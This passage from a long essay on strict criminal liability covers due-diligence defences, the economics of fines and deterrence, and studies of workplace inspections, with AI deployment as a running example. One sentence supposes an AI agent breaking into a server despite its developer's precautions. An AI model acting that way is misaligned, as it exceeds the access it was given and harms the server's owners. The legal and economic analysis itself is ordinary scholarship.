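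Business people sometimes mind even a small fine. In Alphacell v Woodward (1972), a paper manufacturer took its conviction for polluting a river all the way to the House of Lords, although the fine was only £20. Its directors thought they had done everything anyone could reasonably expect.

The small-fine reply fails for the many strict-liability offences that carry imprisonment, including the British food and workplace-safety offences and those in Gammon. Stinneford, in *Punishment without culpability*, points out that Dotterweich could have received three years in prison for his three convictions, and that the Supreme Court never mentioned this. Nor did it mention the five-year maximum in Balint. According to Andrew Ashworth, a leading English criminal lawyer whom Bayliss cites in *Fault in the criminal law*, about half of the 8,000 offences in England and Wales in 2000 imposed strict liability,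 though that half includes offences punished only by a fine.

Packer responded that a legislature can have prison or strict liability for an offence, but "ought not to be allowed to have it both ways". Larkin would write this into American constitutional law by treating imprisonment without proof of fault as cruel and unusual punishment. Defenders of combining the two can answer that judges seldom jail careful people, and that the DeCosters, who went to prison, were not careful. That is probably true, but it weakens the case for a power to imprison without proof of fault, because if only negligent people go to prison in practice, the state would lose little by having to prove their negligence first.

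### Leaving the choice to prosecutors

Justice Murphy complained in Dotterweich that a wide offence leaves officials to decide who deserves conviction. His complaint applies to strict liability generally. Officials make that decision without a hearing, a standard of proof or an appeal. Larkin adds that about 95% of American prosecutions end in plea bargains, and a defendant who cannot argue about his state of mind has little to bargain with.

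The judges in Woodrow saw prosecutors' discretion as a safeguard. According to Singer, one of them, Baron Rolfe, pointed out during argument that excise officials could decline to prosecute an innocent tobacco dealer. Stinneford thinks this trust was misplaced. Between 1952 and 1962, the U.S. Supreme Court heard four cases in which prosecutors had pursued people the Court considered morally innocent. The defendants included Morissette, the scrap collector, and a bookseller who did not know what was in an obscene book he stocked.

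Four cases in ten years show that officials' discretion can fail, but not how often it does, and none of them involved a factory or food business. British factory inspectors and the FDA seem to have chosen more carefully whom to prosecute. The objection is still sound in principle, because a careful defendant who is prosecuted by mistake cannot ask the court to correct it. It is much weaker if the accused can plead reasonable care before a judge.

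### Weakening the message of conviction

People fear criminal conviction partly because it is a disgrace. That disgrace depends on a belief that convicted people generally deserve it. If courts convict many people who don't, the public will take all convictions less seriously, even deserved ones. *Strict Liability's Criminogenic Effect* goes further and warns that a law that loses its moral credibility provokes resistance.

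The argument that convicting without fault weakens the message of a conviction is in tension with the complaint about undeserved censure. Regulatory convictions that still carry enough disgrace to wrong the innocent have not lost much of their message, and the innocent have less to complain about if the disgrace has gone. Both objections could be partly true, since a conviction may ruin a village shop but barely affect a large company. Wootton replied to the first objection that only the punitive idea of criminal law would fall into contempt, and that this would be no loss.

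People also seem able to tell offences apart. Drivers have been fined for speeding for a century without coming to see burglary as minor. The risk is more serious within a single field. Carson argued that breaches of Victorian factory law came to seem less than real crimes. If he was right, owners who had been reckless with workers' lives benefited from the same indifference as those who had been unlucky.

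### Rules that nobody could have known

Henry Hart, the American law professor and not the Oxford philosopher, raised a different problem in *The Aims of the Criminal Law* (1958). People can work out by conscience that murder is wrong, but not what a licensing regulation requires. Whatever the charge, a person who breaks such a rule in ignorance is really guilty of not having read the law. Larkin cites estimates that hundreds of thousands of American federal regulations can lead to criminal liability, and officials' interpretations add to them.

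The complaint that people can be convicted without knowing the rule concerns the doctrine that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, not strict liability. That doctrine applies even to crimes that require fault, so requiring mens rea as to the facts would not help someone who did not know the rule.

Henry Hart also accepted that people who take up an occupation are often under a duty to learn its rules; a dairy, for example, can find out the legal limit for bacteria. His objection is most persuasive where reading the statute doesn't help because even judges disagree about what it requires. For such cases, the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state legislatures, proposed a defence for people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law later found to be wrong. It proposed another for people unaware of a law that had not been made reasonably available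 to them. Both defences would work equally well alongside strict liability.

### When "knowingly" makes no difference

Putting a mental element back into the offence is not enough to meet all of these objections, as Simons (1997) shows in *When is Strict Criminal Liability Just*. He imagines a legislature that proposes five years in prison for anyone who causes a forest fire, however innocently. After law professors protest, the legislature instead makes it a crime to knowingly carry a match in or near a forest, with five years in prison if the match causes a fire. A careful camper who suffers a freak accident still goes to prison for five years. A statute that punished "knowingly deploying" an AI system that later caused harm would have the same defect, since every developer knows that it has deployed its model.

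Some offences that look strict are really rules against carelessness, where the legislature has decided in advance what counts as careless. A speed limit, for example, replaces an argument about whether each driver was going dangerously fast. If Parliament forbids shops to store milk above a certain temperature, a shopkeeper who breaks the rule has usually been careless, even though the prosecution doesn't have to prove it. Convicting her is much easier to justify than convicting her for bacteria she could not detect. Strict offences are therefore likely to be fairer when they forbid specific conduct within the accused's control than when they punish a result.

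### What is left when the accused is a large company

A company has no life to plan and cannot go to prison. It exists because the law allows people to create it, usually on terms that protect its shareholders from its debts. Hart's argument about individual freedom therefore has little direct application to it. (A shopkeeper who trades through a company she owns is a different matter, because the fine comes out of her living.)

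The people behind a large company can still lose money. If a court fines a company £100 million, a pension fund that owns 1% of the shares loses about £1 million, although its members have probably never heard of the offence. Workers may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices. Shareholders have a weak complaint, since they profit when the company saves money on precautions and can spread their investments. Workers have a stronger one. But the same losses follow when a company pays damages or is fined for deliberate fraud, so they count against large corporate fines in general and only slightly against convicting without fault. They are a reason to keep the fine modest when the company was careful.

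Harm to named managers is more troubling. When a court convicts a company over an explosion, newspapers will identify the person who ran the plant, and readers will assume that he was to blame. A trial that never examines fault gives him no chance to clear his name. A manager's own risk of conviction depends on the statute, and is greater for an American food executive under Park than for a British director under section 37 of the 1974 Act. A legislature that wants strict liability for companies can avoid most of this injustice by requiring proof of fault to convict an individual.

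The censure objection can also be made as an objection to false labelling. Customers, investors and public bodies use convictions to judge whom to trust. If a careful company and a reckless one have the same conviction, the record misleads everyone who relies on it, and the reckless company can pass its conviction off as a technicality. For example, a developer whose AI agent broke into a server despite the best precautions known at the time would have the same record as one that had skipped its tests. The misleading record harms the public as much as the careful company, so the objection holds even though companies have no feelings.

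A company's size matters a great deal to the objection about unknowable rules. A large company has lawyers and often helps write the rules, so it can rarely plead ignorance. It has a real grievance only if nobody, including the regulator, could have told it what the law required. Size makes no difference to the objections about prosecutors and the message of conviction, because those concern officials and the public.

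### Why some critics accept a civil penalty

Singer explains that the Model Penal Code would largely replace strict-liability crimes with non-criminal "violations". Critics who think the injustice lies in undeserved censure can accept this. A civil penalty makes a company pay for a breach without labelling the company a criminal. This keeps the record accurate and avoids diluting the censure that a criminal conviction carries for people who deserve it.

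Legislatures may also choose the criminal law for weaker reasons than they suggest. Henry Hart suspected that they sometimes used it for lack of imagination. Larkin suspects that they use it to save money, because existing police officers can enforce a new crime, while a civil scheme needs new staff. If either is right, many strict-liability crimes do not reflect a considered judgement that offenders deserve condemnation.

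Relabelling criminal penalties as civil does less to answer the objection if it rests on Hart's premise about fair opportunity, because that premise concerns burdens of any kind. A civil penalty that bankrupts a careful shopkeeper is as unfair to her as a criminal fine of the same size, and the lower civil standard of proof makes a mistake more likely. On this view, civil penalties without fault are acceptable only if they are moderate or fall on organisations that can absorb them.

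For large companies, the civil route therefore meets most of the moral objections with little lost. But if managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a civil penalty also mislabels their conduct, by understating how wrong it was. It seems fairest to impose a civil penalty for the breach alone and to reserve conviction for negligence or worse, unless the threat of conviction makes careful companies safer in a way that civil penalties cannot. Moral argument cannot settle whether it does, because that depends on how companies behave.

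### Does a due-diligence defence answer the complaint?

The other way to protect careful defendants is to keep the crime but let them prove they took reasonable care. *Justifications for Imposing Strict and Absolute Criminal Liability* (Wong, 2024) argues for such a "halfway house". Duff distinguishes liability from answerability, the duty to give an explanation, and in his terms this defence leaves answerability strict but not liability. Under section 21 of the Food Safety Act, for example, a seller of unsafe food must answer for it in court once the prosecutor proves the sale, but she is liable to conviction only if her answer is inadequate.

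Duff finds this less strange than lawyers often suppose. If you drive into a neighbour's parked car, he can fairly expect you to explain yourself before he has any evidence that you were careless. You might say that the steering failed without warning, and then he would have no reason to blame you. But your neighbour can't fine you or give you a criminal record if he doubts your story, so Duff doesn't claim that the courts should generally follow the same rule.

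The defence protects a careful person only if she can prove her care. Suppose that in 20 cases the evidence of care is evenly balanced. All 20 sellers have failed to prove their defence, so the court convicts them all, although about ten were probably careful. The defence reduces the number of blameless people convicted, and the objection is now about the presumption of innocence, but those ten sellers suffer the same injustice as they would have without the defence.

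A lighter burden on the defendant would reduce the problem. Duff considers a merely evidential burden more acceptable, and Chief Justice Lamer wanted much the same in Canada. But prosecutors would then have to prove carelessness from outside the organisation, a difficulty that worried the court in Sault Ste. Marie.

That difficulty is greatest with large companies, which can also best afford to keep records and lose least from a mistaken conviction. There is a reasonable case for making them prove in full that they took care. The case is much weaker for a shopkeeper, or for a former manager who no longer has access to the company's files. If either could go to prison, the prosecutor should have to prove fault.

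## What does the economics of deterrence predict?

In economists' standard model, a company treats fines as a price and takes a precaution if the cost is less than the fines it expects to avoid. The model leaves out shame, habit and respect for the law, but it gives clear predictions about when a strict-liability offence should improve safety and when it should fail.

In these models, "strict liability" means that a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Criminal lawyers call this absolute liability. Under the economists' "negligence rule", a company that took enough care pays nothing. An offence with a due-diligence defence works much like the negligence rule, apart from the burden of proof.

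### How large should the fine be?

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the basic model. A firm spends x on care. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. If the harm would cost society h, the expected total cost of care and accidents is

x + p(x)h

This total is lowest at the level of care, x*, where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

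The firm does not bear h itself. It pays a fine, F, and only if the authorities catch it, which happens with probability q. It therefore chooses x to minimise

x + q·p(x)·F

The fine F should equal the harm h divided by q, the probability that an offender is punished. If half of all offenders escape, for example, the fine should be twice the harm. The firm's expected fine then equals the expected harm, p(x)h, where x is its spending on precautions and p(x) is the probability of harm. The firm therefore minimises x + p(x)h and chooses x*, the socially optimal level of precaution. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) traces this rule through Gary Becker to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that punishments should be more severe when they are less certain. The fine can be smaller if the firm already expects the harm to cost it money through damages and lost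 customers.

Suppose a firm could cause $10 billion of harm by deploying an AI system, and a $60 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society, because it reduces expected harm by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The firm will buy it only if it expects to save more than $60 million in fines.

| Situation | Expected saving in fines | Does the firm buy the precaution? |
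|---|---|---|
| The fine is $10 billion and punishment is certain | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | Yes |
| The fine is $10 billion but offenders escape half the time | 1% × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million | No |
| The fine is $10 billion but the firm has only $2 billion | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million | No |
| The fine is $1 million | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 | No |

In the second case, a fine of $20 billion would bring the saving back to $100 million. In the last case, the precaution costs 6,000 times what it saves.

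If punishment were certain, any fine above $6 billion would have given the firm enough reason to take this precaution. But a legislature could choose that figure only if it knew what the precaution cost. A fine based on the harm gives the firm a reason to find and take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, including ones that no official has heard of.

### Why the negligence rule allows too much activity

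A negligence rule can produce the same care. If the law clearly requires the $60 million precaution, a firm without it expects to pay 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. A firm with it pays no fine even if the harm occurs. The precaution therefore saves the firm $200 million in expected fines, compared with $100 million under strict liability, which gives the firm a stronger incentive to buy it.

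Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules differ in how much of an activity they allow. Suppose a firm would earn $120 million from a deployment before paying for a $60 million precaution. Even with the precaution, there is a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm, which adds $100 million to the expected cost. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution isn't liable for the remaining harm, so it expects to make $60 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $40 million, so it cancels the deployment or waits until the system is safer.

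In theory a court could find a careful firm negligent for deploying at all, but it would have to work out how much deployment is desirable, which courts seldom try to do. Courts also cannot enforce care they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, perhaps, how closely a frontier AI developer's engineers read their test results. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to take such care even if no one observes it.

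This advantage assumes that the firm receives most of the benefit its activity creates. Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence for AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, partly because much of the benefit of risky AI development goes to other people. If the $120 million deployment also brought $100 million of benefits to people who paid nothing for them, it would be worth $220 million to society and cost $160 million. Strict liability would then stop a deployment that should go ahead. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for uses of AI whose risks fall mainly on outsiders and whose profits go mainly to the developer.

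### When a $5 million file is enough

The negligence rule works in the model because the court can see whether the firm took the precaution. Suppose instead that the court judges diligence from documents, and that a $5 million file of policies, risk assessments and sign-offs will satisfy it without reducing the risk at all. The fine is $10 billion, and punishment is certain unless the defence succeeds.

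| What the firm buys | Cost | Expected fine | Total cost to the firm | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| The precaution, without the file | $60 million | $100 million | $160 million | $100 million |
| The precaution and the file | $65 million | $0 | $65 million | $100 million |
| The file alone | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $200 million |

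The firm buys only the file. Without the defence it would have bought the precaution, so the defence doubles the expected harm. A larger fine would not help, because the firm does not expect to pay it.

The outcome changes if courts sometimes recognise an empty file. If they do so 30% of the time, a firm relying on the file alone expects $60 million in fines, which equals the cost of the precaution. Above that rate, it buys the precaution as well. If the fine were $20 billion, the break-even rate would be 15%. Larger fines and more competent courts can therefore partly substitute for each other, but no fine is large enough to make the firm buy the precaution if courts never recognise an empty file.

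NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) therefore argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely because it has adopted an "ostensibly effective" compliance programme. Evidence is needed to show how often firms produce compliance records instead of taking precautions. Some records do reduce risk, as the safety certificates for power presses may have done.

### Uncertain standards can cause too much care or too little

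Firms often do not know which precautions a court will accept. Courts will sometimes ask for too much and sometimes for too little, and Calfee and Craswell show that these random errors need not cancel out, even if courts are right on average.

Uncertainty gives a firm less reason to take care, because a careless firm may escape liability. But it may also lead the firm to take more care than is worthwhile, because each extra precaution improves its chance of paying nothing.

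Either effect can be stronger in the AI example. Suppose the court would accept the $60 million precaution half the time, but 90% of the time if the firm also spent $30 million on a second measure that barely affected safety. The second measure reduces the expected fine from $50 million to $10 million, so the firm buys it. Now suppose instead that the court is erratic and would acquit the firm 60% of the time with no precaution and 70% of the time with the $60 million one. Taking no precaution costs the firm $80 million in expected fines, while buying the precaution costs it $90 million including expected fines, so the firm doesn't buy it.

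The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on how closely the verdict is tied to the firm's conduct. Uncertainty tends to produce extra care when courts respond to real differences in safety, but firms will spend the extra money on documents if courts respond to differences in documentation. Firms that dislike risk will overspend even more.

Uncertainty also complicates the rule that the fine should equal h/q. The rule works when the chance of punishment does not depend on how careful the firm was. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, confirms that it generally fails when better conduct makes punishment less likely. The right fine may then be less than h/q, and Calfee and Craswell find cases in which it is less than the harm.

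### Firms that cannot pay

A fine larger than a firm's assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not build, and spend too little on safety.

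This problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. In the AI example, the precaution halves the chance that a strictly liable firm loses everything, so the firm needs about $6 billion in assets before a $60 million precaution is worth buying. Under a clear negligence rule, the precaution removes the risk of a fine, so about $3 billion is enough. This ranking depends on the model's assumptions, however. Shavell treated care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence.

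The problem is common. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of American federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused. The problem is worse when offenders are hard to catch, because the h/q rule then requires a larger fine. If the authorities catch only one offender in ten, the fine for a $10 billion harm is $100 billion.

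Compulsory insurance could help with damages, though usually not with criminal fines. A firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it could never pay. If the law requires full cover, the firm has to take account of the whole risk through its premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this improves care only if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. If they cannot, an insured firm has less reason to take care than it would without insurance. A minimum-asset rule avoids that problem, but it may exclude small firms that do valuable work.

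Another remedy is to punish a firm for omitting the precaution before anyone is harmed, as factory law did with unfenced machines. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering that a firm is operating without the $60 million precaution. Any fine above $120 million then makes the precaution worth buying, and a firm with $2 billion could pay a fine of that size. The drawback is that the legislature or regulator must specify the precaution, whereas a fine for the harm would leave that choice to the firm.

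### Why a firm might avoid looking for its own violations

A firm can also reduce harm by monitoring its employees. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that strict corporate liability can discourage this. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence of the violations that still occur, and prosecutors may use that evidence against the firm.

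Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the problem with a firm whose employees will commit five violations if it does not monitor them and three if it does. Without monitoring, the authorities detect one violation in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, they detect half, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore saves money by not monitoring. Raising the fine makes this worse, because the extra half fine grows with it.

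The effect applies only to measures that make detection more likely. A firm can also prevent violations by locking up dangerous materials, screening new employees or tying managers' pay to long-run profits. Strict liability encourages these measures well because they create little evidence against the firm, but it works poorly for encouraging firms to record telephone calls, investigate suspicions and report what they find.

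Frontier AI developers depend heavily on measures of this second type, including dangerous-capability tests and logs of their agents' actions. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which is troubling because society relies on them to discover those risks. The analogy with employees is imperfect, since a developer that finds a fault in a model can often correct it before it causes harm. If the developer can correct most of the faults it finds, testing will still reduce its expected fines. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for faults that are expensive to fix and that outsiders would probably never trace to the developer.

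### Lower penalties for firms that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to charge a lower fine per violation to firms that monitored properly and reported what they found, and a higher fine to all other firms. Both fines follow the h/q rule. In their example, the chance of detection is one in two with monitoring, so the lower fine is twice the harm. Without monitoring, the chance is one in five, so the higher fine is five times the harm.

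A firm that does not monitor then expects to pay 5h (five violations × 1/5 × 5h). A firm that monitors expects to pay 3h (three violations × 1/2 × 2h). Monitoring saves the firm 2h, which equals the harm from the two violations it prevents. The firm will therefore monitor whenever monitoring costs less than the harm it prevents.

Reporting needs a stronger incentive because the violation has already happened. Suppose the firm discovers a violation that outsiders would find only one time in five. If it reports, it pays 2h for certain. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-five chance of paying 5h, an expected cost of h. The higher fine must exceed 10h before reporting is less expensive than silence, and a fine that large may bring back the problem of firms that cannot pay. In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general economic case for leniency towards people who report themselves,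 arguing in part that it spares the state the cost of discovering the offence.

Others have proposed a privilege that would keep a firm's internal audits out of court altogether, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had some form of this for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that a full privilege also protects the guilty employees. Under a narrower rule that protected only the firm, the firm would have to trust prosecutors to ignore what it had told them.

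Since 1991, the American federal sentencing guidelines for organisations have reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes. Arlen (2012) finds in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reductions are least adequate for crimes by managers of large firms, where internal detection matters most. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, she also argues that the rewards should go to firms whose owners and senior managers took no part in the crime.

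This remedy requires courts to judge whether a firm's monitoring was good enough, so a firm might again buy the $5 million file. But the file does less damage if it only reduces the fine. Suppose it lowers the fine in the AI example from $15 billion to $10 billion. With the file alone, a firm's total expected cost is $205 million. Adding the precaution lowers that to $165 million, so the firm buys both. The remaining fine also still gives firms a reason to cancel deployments that are too dangerous even with good precautions.

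A careful company would still have to pay something under this scheme, but it need not be convicted. Arlen and Kraakman note that the lower tier could be civil and the higher tier criminal.

### What a conviction adds to a fine

In the basic model, a criminal fine and a civil penalty of the same size deter equally. Arlen says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime* that most economists therefore see no need for corporate criminal liability. She disagrees, and the model supports her view if it includes all the losses that result from a conviction.

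A convicted company may lose licences or become ineligible for government contracts (debarment). *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* points out that these consequences and the damage to its reputation can destroy a company even when the fine is modest. In the AI example, a $1 million fine would be enough to deter the firm if a conviction also cost it about $6 billion in lost business. But debarment is a crude penalty because its severity depends on how much the company sells to the government, not on the harm it caused. A government that relies on a company's products may also be reluctant to exclude it.

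Reputational effects are harder to measure. In *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, Buell (2022) considers conviction's distinctive effect on reputation the strongest argument for corporate criminal liability, but says researchers still need to establish how it works and on which audiences. *Battle for our Souls* (2023) argues that the law can also deter by expressing condemnation, because people care about others as well as themselves. Both effects should be weaker under absolute liability because it also convicts careful companies.

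Conviction can also reach the managers who make the decisions. A manager who saves $60 million this year may have left before any accident happens, and the shareholders will pay the fine. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) argues that managers are good targets for incentives because of their power over employees, and that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on them. The threat of prison or a ban from the industry deters managers even if the company has no money left. In theory, managers will demand higher pay for the risk of liability for accidents, so the company still bears some of the cost.

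Personal liability may also make managers too cautious. The company pays for the $60 million precaution, but the manager who orders it gets the protection, so she may order it even when it is not worth the money. She has the same reason to order the $5 million file.

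## Do these offences make workplaces and products safer?

The evidence is much better on enforcement than on strict liability itself. Researchers have measured what happens to injuries after an inspector visits a firm, fines it or names it in a press release, but have hardly ever measured what happens when a legislature stops requiring proof of a guilty mind.

### Choosing workplaces by lottery

Inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors go where people are getting hurt. A factory with unusually many injuries one year will probably have fewer the next, whether or not an inspector comes. The best studies avoid this problem by using workplaces that a regulator picked at random for inspection.

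California's safety regulator randomly selected some firms for inspection in industries with many injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. The researchers did not know which other firms the regulator could have selected, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the evidence as only "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

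The same researchers later studied a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that often used a lottery to decide which workplaces to inspect. The programme covered the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average. The sample included 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so an actual inspection reduced injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a result this large about 7% of the time, just missing the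 usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The published estimate is larger. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The longer period explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that within three years OSHA had inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which hid part of the effect until the researchers adjusted for it. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, excluding employers' spending. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most.

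These studies measure the combined effect of the visit, any orders to fix hazards and any fine. They also cover a system in which liability is not fully strict, because to impose a fine OSHA must normally show that the employer knew of the hazard or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Nearly all of its fines are civil. Inspections can therefore reduce injuries without strict criminal liability, at least where the regulator can order repairs and fine firms that knew or should have known of a hazard.

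### One press release and 210 inspections

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines. The cutoff was $40,000, according to Safety+Health magazine. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA tells local newspapers about the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity.

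After OSHA named an employer in a press release, nearby employers in the same industry complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

This is the best evidence that public censure deters companies. It is consistent with what British inspectors told the Robens committee around 1970, when they said they valued the bad local publicity a prosecution attracted. But OSHA was publicising civil fines, so the evidence doesn't show that a conviction is necessary. It also doesn't show whether publicity would still work if the regulator regularly named employers who had done nothing wrong.

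The publicity a conviction receives also depends on who controls the coverage. Canadian food officials interviewed for the Law Reform Commission of Canada's *Studies on Strict Liability* (1974) suspected that newspapers reported the convictions of corner shops prominently, while a large retailer that bought advertising could have its conviction reported near the back.

### Do the penalties matter?

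An inspector who finds a hazard can give advice, order a repair or impose a fine. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies to try to separate the effects of these responses. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

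The findings support detecting hazards and compelling firms to remove them at least as much as they support punishment. Inspectors penalise firms where they find something wrong, and those firms have more room to improve than firms that pass. The review also counted an order to fix a hazard as a penalty and found that orders alone were effective, as OHS Canada reported. A British improvement notice would therefore count as a penalty, although it carries no fine unless the firm ignores it.

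A 2013 Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, is more cautious. It concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rates the evidence as low or very low quality. Tompa and colleagues reasonably gave weight to agreement between studies, but studies with the same selection problem may agree because they are biased in the same way.

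### Deterring corporate crime in general

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the widest review of the evidence, covering workplace safety, price-fixing, pollution, financial fraud and other corporate offences. It identified 265 eligible studies and combined the results of those with usable figures. Some studies compared two groups, such as firms under different laws, and others calculated a correlation between enforcement and offending. The table gives the main results for companies from studies that used data from a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

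| What the studies examined | Number of results and type | Average effect | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 group comparisons | 0.02 | Borderline |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 correlations | 0.08 | Yes |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 group comparisons | 0.20 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 8 group comparisons | 0.87 | Unlikely |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 correlations | −0.06 | Yes |
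| Several measures together | 6 correlations | 0.11 | Unlikely |

Regulatory policy appears to work very well or not at all, depending on how researchers measured it. The combined measures do better than chance, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. For punitive sanctions, the plausible range in the group comparisons is −1.10 to 1.50, which includes both a large increase and a large decrease in offending. The studies are too few and too varied to show whether punishment works. The older and less rigorous ones also tended to report stronger deterrence, which is a reason to distrust the more encouraging results.

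A revised version, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. It recommended combining several kinds of intervention, much like the "responsive regulation" associated with John Braithwaite, in which officials begin with persuasion and escalate if it fails. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the work's diligence but acknowledged the limits of most of its tests. The evaluation body 3ie rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as low, and in 2020 the researchers published a plan to update it.

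It is hard to measure whether strict liability improves safety, partly because nobody routinely counts corporate offences, as *Building Better Compliance* points out. Government surveys of households pick up burglaries that victims never reported, but for companies, researchers often have only the violations that regulators found. If inspections double and recorded violations rise, firms may be behaving worse, or inspectors may just be catching more violations.

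### Officials look for fault anyway

If officials prosecute only people they consider blameworthy, abolishing mens rea changes less than one would expect from reading the statute. Carson's 1970 survey had shown that British factory inspectors rarely prosecuted. A University of Kent team, whose work the Law Commission published, tried to find out what distinguished the cases that were prosecuted. They compared 22 firms that an inspector had recommended for prosecution with 21 similar firms that had not been recommended.

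One pair was two small garages in poor condition. At the first, workers complained, and the inspectorate prosecuted without first giving advice. The court fined the firm £10. At the second, the owner had done nothing five months after the first inspection, but the inspector was satisfied that he would act and took no further action. The researchers thought the workers' complaint and the first firm's uncooperative attitude might explain the difference.

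Even a recommendation to prosecute often did not lead to a prosecution. Eleven of the 22 recommendations arose from inspections or complaints rather than accidents, and senior inspectors approved only five of those. At a small sawmill, three years of requests for better heating had achieved nothing. The inspectorate authorised a prosecution, then withdrew it when a director promised to comply at once. A later check found that the firm had taken some action, but not enough to comply with the law. Inspectors used prosecution mainly to get hazards fixed, so there seemed little point in going to court once a firm had started fixing them.

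A minister told the House of Commons in 1972 that decisions to prosecute took account of the offender's attitude to his legal obligations, as well as the seriousness of the breach and the degree of risk (Hansard, 1972).

Keith Hawkins found much the same among English water-pollution officers in *Environment and Enforcement* (1984). They bargained with polluters, often for months, and saw prosecution as a last resort, mostly for people they thought had been deliberate, careless or defiant. Genevra Richardson's 1987 review of the empirical research described this reluctance to prosecute when no one was at fault across several British agencies. In the United States, Brickey (1982) argued that restrained enforcement also softened strict liability for corporate officers, and defended the strict standard partly for that reason.

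Researchers for the Canadian commission tested the pattern more systematically by comparing 100 prosecutions for misleading advertising with 100 cases that officials had closed without prosecution. The law did not generally require proof that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone. Officials accepted the advertiser's claim of an honest mistake in only four of the prosecuted cases, and they dropped one of those. Honest mistake or a similar excuse was a factor in roughly a quarter of the closed cases. The researchers estimated from these samples that officials prosecuted 3% to 12% of apparently faultless advertisers in cases about prices, and about 1% in other cases.

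The same commission found a simpler system for short-weight sales. Officials warned a shopkeeper whose scales were wrong, visited again, and prosecuted if they found more short-weight sales. The warning largely settled the question of fault, because a trader who had received one could hardly plead ignorance.

These studies rely on what officials wrote in their files, and officials may have believed an excuse more readily when they already had another reason to close the case. Still, the British and Canadian findings are similar and suggest that, in practice, strict liability mainly makes it easier to convict people whom officials already consider at fault. British workplace deaths fit this interpretation. Ozdemir (2023) found that about 46% of 759 deaths from 2008 to 2016 led to punishment under health and safety law, while only 13 led to a charge of gross negligence manslaughter. Many of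 these employers were probably not grossly negligent, so the difference in what prosecutors had to prove cannot explain the whole gap.

### What would isolate strict liability?

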